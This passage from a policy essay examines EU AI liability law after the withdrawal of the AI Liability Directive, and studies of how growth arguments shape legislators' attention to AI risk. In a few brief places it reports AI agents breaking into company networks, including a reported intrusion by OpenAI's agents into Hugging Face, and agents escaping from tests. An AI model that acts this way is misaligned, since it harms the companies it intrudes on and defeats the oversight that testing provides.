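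Studies for Parliament's legal affairs committee also criticised the Commission's work, but concluded that the EU needed better liability rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024) found the cost-benefit analysis incomplete, especially for strict liability, and proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator so that victims would know whom to sue. Bertolini considered the original directive worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

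The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025. In December an overwhelming majority of the legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

### What product liability still covers

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage from a defect even if they were not careless. Courts can order them to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

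The directive covers death and injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Verfassungsblog describes important exclusions. The table shows how the rules apply to five cases.

| Harm from defective AI | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool injures a patient | Yes |
| An assistant deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| Hiring software discriminates against an applicant | No, unless it also causes a covered harm such as injury |
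| Bad advice ruins crops that a farmer grew for sale | No, because the crops are commercial property |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's network | No, because only individuals can claim |

Victims in the last three cases would have to sue under national law, and the withdrawn directive would have made their claims easier to prove. So a European farmer has much the same problem as an Indian one. Even in covered cases, manufacturers can avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on the market. This defence is most useful to developers of the newest models, whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

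### The question returns

Incidents in 2026 supplied some of the evidence the Commission had lacked. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some of these incidents reportedly happened during testing, which raised the question of who is responsible before a product is on sale.

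In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told them they were living on "a completely different planet" while European developers fell behind. She thought the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei had already answered that argument in an interview, saying that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating a victim. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, the commissioner in the debate, blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council".

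The centre-right was divided. In the same debate, Voss asked for an international inspection system with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Not all developers oppose liability either. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kokalari also understates how much the AI Act and liability depend on each other. Verfassungsblog explains that courts can use the Act's duties as a standard for deciding whether a company was at fault. Because of the Omnibus, a rejected job applicant cannot cite a breach of the high-risk duties in a national court until December 2027.

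## Does the growth argument itself change what legislators attend to?

Members of the European Parliament who opposed the AI Liability Directive warned that it would burden small firms. They may have opposed it for other reasons and chosen an argument that suited their vote, so the warning does not prove that concern for growth made them give less weight to victims. The growth argument changes what legislators attend to only if the same legislators, with the same remit and evidence, would have weighed the risks differently without it.

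Since nobody can rerun a committee inquiry without the growth argument, researchers can instead test an argument's effect by randomly choosing which legislators receive it and comparing them with the others.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023) report the closest test so far in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300. Each office received one of six emails at random, all inviting it to a webinar on AI.

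Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had one version that stressed technological competition and another that stressed ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition software.

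Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the linked material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 34 percent higher for stories than for the control emails and 28 percent higher for expert information, and the two were about equally effective. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with the ethics framing as with the competition framing.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, so the experiment is good evidence that legislators don't need an economic reason to take an interest in AI. It is weaker evidence about how they weigh risks. An aide may have been the one who clicked the link, and a click shows interest in a subject but not what the reader thought afterwards. An office that opened the email about China may have thought only about competition, or may have attended the webinar and learned about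 bias, and the experiment counted both as engagement.

The 34 percent is also a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 offices engaged with the control email, about 13 engaged with a story. Equal-sized groups would have had about 1,200 offices each, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the frames. The experiment's economic frame stressed competition, so the result may not apply to a forecast such as India's $500 billion.

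### What members of Congress posted

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019 with 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI. The study used keywords to identify three frames, and a tweet could contain more than one.

The table gives the estimated rise in congressional tweets in weeks when the number of public tweets was one standard deviation higher than usual. Standard deviation measures how much the weekly number normally varies.

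| Subject | Tweets by members of Congress | Rise when the public tweeted more | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1,477 | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation | 417 | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 413 | 13.1% | No |
| Competition | 187 | 3.7% | No |

Public discussion predicted congressional attention only when it was general or economic. This is thin evidence that economic talk reaches legislators more easily. The estimate for ethics is about two-thirds as large as the one for innovation, a difference of a fifth of a tweet a week. The people who use the hashtag are also an unusual public, with about 19 percent of their tweets mentioning innovation and 5 percent mentioning ethics. Schiff warns that an outside event could have prompted both the public and legislators to tweet, so the results don't prove that one influenced the other.

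Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while innovation remained a common theme. Members began to discuss ethics without giving up the economic case. The rise in ethics tweets would be hard to explain if the growth argument had crowded out concern about harm. The tweets do not show whether members wanted to do anything about the harms they mentioned.

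### What parliaments debated

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. Members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's legislators linked AI to innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament focused on ethical governance. Swiss legislators said little about AI, and mostly discussed regulation when they did.

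ChatGPT reached all four legislatures at about the same time, so the technology alone cannot explain why they emphasised different things. Framing AI in terms of economic growth also did not keep harm out of the debate. But debate does not always lead to action. Congress discussed AI much more after 2022 and still passed no general law on it.

Most of these data predate 2025, when supporters of the American moratorium and of the EU's Digital Omnibus used growth as an argument against existing rules. Legislators may show interest in an email about ethics and still drop a safeguard when companies say how much it will cost them.

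The newest and widest study, Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments, including those of India, the UK and the US, from January 2023 to April 2026. A language model picked out 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work and recorded whether each described a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. Human coders checked a sample and mostly agreed with the model.

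Support for adoption, such as public investment, made up 55 percent of the responses speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 22 percent, training 21 percent, and compensation for workers only 2 percent. Speakers who called AI an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment, while those who called it a threat leaned towards regulation.

The growth frame may have changed legislators' choices, but this pattern could also arise if legislators picked a frame to suit the remedy they already wanted. Party strongly predicted the frame. In speeches that took a clear view, conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunity 80 to 86 percent of the time, while radical left parties mentioned a threat about 90 percent of the time. The parties differed much less in how often they discussed AI and work. Party may therefore determine both the frame and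 the remedy, in which case the frame would have little effect of its own.

The categories are also broad. About 15 percent of the threats concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is a growth argument. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media made up 36 percent of the content on regulation, so some of the demand for rules came from concern for another industry. Because Chueri and Törnberg analysed only speeches about work, the study can't show whether growth arguments displaced concern about weapons or the loss of human control.

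### How state legislators voted

Votes commit legislators more than speeches do. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 1,700 votes cast by legislators in 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They separated consumer protection bills from the rest, which mostly concerned economic development.

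Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for a consumer protection bill. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills. Growth measures may therefore be easier to pass because they are less divisive, whatever legislators think of the risks. Republicans still had an estimated 84 percent chance of voting for a consumer protection bill, since bills that reach a final vote usually pass.

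States with higher unemployment and inflation adopted fewer AI laws. If economic worries simply led legislators to favour growth, these states should have passed more laws promoting AI. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared voters would see AI as a threat to jobs. Their analysis did not separate laws promoting AI from laws protecting people from its harms, so it can't show whether economic trouble held back protective laws more.

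Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks not too difficult to address, and the view that those risks are a major concern. Seventy-three percent said the risks are a major concern, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

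In this survey, the parties agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about the remedy. A growth argument might have more influence on which remedy legislators support than on whether they see a problem. On the four-step check, committees would then examine a risk but recommend little. However, only about 2 percent of the invited legislators took part, and they may have cared more about AI than their colleagues did.

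More recent bills also suggest that the growth argument has not kept regulation off the agenda. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that 62 percent would regulate AI and a quarter would only create task forces, studies or reports, which leaves about 13 percent that would promote AI. Proposing a bill is easier than passing one, though. Parinandi and colleagues counted 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which only 27 became law.

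### Other explanations for neglected risks

The UK committees' reports are good evidence that a committee's remit affects what legislators attend to. But remit is not always a separate explanation from the growth argument, because that argument can shape the question a committee receives.

Democrats introduced 173 state AI bills and Republicans 84, according to a Brookings count that PYMNTS reported. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 state bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* and found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states were the most active. Older and poorer states may lack the money and staff to write such laws even when their legislators see the danger.

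Party also affects which risks legislators see. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. These differences concern security more than growth. Party seems to matter less for companion chatbots, whose dangers both parties took up in 2026. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on the subject and enacted 14 by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). The parties differed mainly over age checks and parental supervision.

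Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after allowing for ideology. This could explain part of the tone of India's committee, whose chair came from the governing party.

**Lobbying.** Some organisations supply legislators with growth arguments directly. ALEC writes model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, and its *State AI Policy Toolkit* recommends a "light-touch, pro-innovation approach" and the removal of outdated rules. It also promises to protect consumers and children from "real harms", much as the House Task Force wanted policymakers to focus on demonstrable ones. The toolkit shows what ALEC wants legislators to think, but not whether it persuades them.

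Companies also lobby for regulation when AI threatens their business. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Bail insurers earn money when defendants need bail, and their trade association helped to draft the bill. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, then unanimously passed a version that opened the software to public inspection. Lobbyists helped to win this safeguard, and a dispute about racial bias, more than one about growth, weakened it.

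Two Colorado bills suggest that who testifies can affect how legislators vote. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed or sought major changes to a bill on algorithms in insurance, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to limit face recognition by police and schools, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had.

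The two bills differed in other ways. The first put duties on private insurers, while the second restricted public bodies, and an association of police chiefs supported a pause in buying the technology. The comparison still suggests that a committee should be careful with a witness list like the one Leach found at the Senate hearings, where most witnesses had ties to the technology industry.

A legislator may sincerely believe, after weighing the evidence, that a risk is small or that delay would lead to more deaths. In that case the growth argument may have persuaded the legislator on its merits, which is how debate should work. The problem arises when legislators give a risk less weight without examining it, which the second step of the check would reveal.

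### The Indian and British reports of 2026

India's communications committee and the Commons business committee both began their 2026 reports with AI's economic benefits, but only the British committee made firm requests about harm. So a growth argument does not always lead a committee to neglect risk. But the two committees differed in almost every other way that could affect how they treat risk.

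| | India's communications committee | Commons business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Witnesses | Almost all government officials | Former AI company employees, developers, a safety institute |
| Organisation of its proposals | Mostly by ministry | By gaps in the safety framework |
| Recent events | Before Anthropic announced Mythos | After Mythos, and after AI agents had escaped from tests |
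| Requests about harm | Mostly hopes and updates | Duties on developers and power to halt deployment |

Any of the first four rows could explain the last one, and two reports aren't enough to tell which does. The British committee might have written a much weaker report in March, and the Indian committee might have asked for more if it had heard from engineers who had resigned over safety. Adding the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which also wanted firm controls, doesn't help much, because it had a different remit from the other two committees and began its inquiry before either event in the table.

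The reports also record mainly what members agreed to publish. If the Indian members discussed a stricter recommendation but dropped it to reach consensus, the published text would look the same as if nobody had thought of it.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would begin with an experiment run by the research services of several parliaments. Every legislator who took part would receive the same accurate briefing on AI in hospitals. It would describe an everyday harm, a misuse and a catastrophic risk in equal detail. Only the first page would differ:

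- One group would read a growth forecast.
- One group would read about a past accident.
- One group would read a neutral description of how hospitals use AI.

Each participant would then choose six witnesses from a list of 20 and write three recommendations. Researchers who did not know which first page a participant had read would score the recommendations with the four-step check. If the growth argument narrows attention, its readers should choose fewer witnesses on harm than the neutral group, and fewer of the risks they raise should reach the last two steps. Results from the accident page would show whether reading about risk first makes people overlook benefits. Everyone would see all three pages afterwards, so that no one left with a one-sided view.

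The participants could also compare complete policies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people choose between paired proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differ in whether they aim to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or companies make the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. Giving legislators the same choices after the briefing would show whether the growth forecast made them more willing to give up safety for innovation.

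The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. Suppose half of the neutral group recommended a safeguard with a named actor and a date. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent in the other group, the researchers would need about 390 people per group, and to detect a fall to 45 percent, about 1,560. The survey by Jacobson and colleagues had 129 participants. A sample of that size, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a fall to about 27 percent. Several parliaments would have to cooperate, and the study would probably need to include legislators' staff, who often draft the questions and recommendations.

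Committees negotiate, so the researchers would also need to study real reports. They could collect AI reports from many parliaments and record each committee's remit, witnesses, party balance and date, and how far it pursued each risk and growth proposal. Comparing reports by the same committee over time would hold many of these factors constant. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee is a good candidate because it wrote about AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026, with a different question each time. If committees also released their first drafts after a few years, researchers could see which risks members removed before publication and what they replaced them with.
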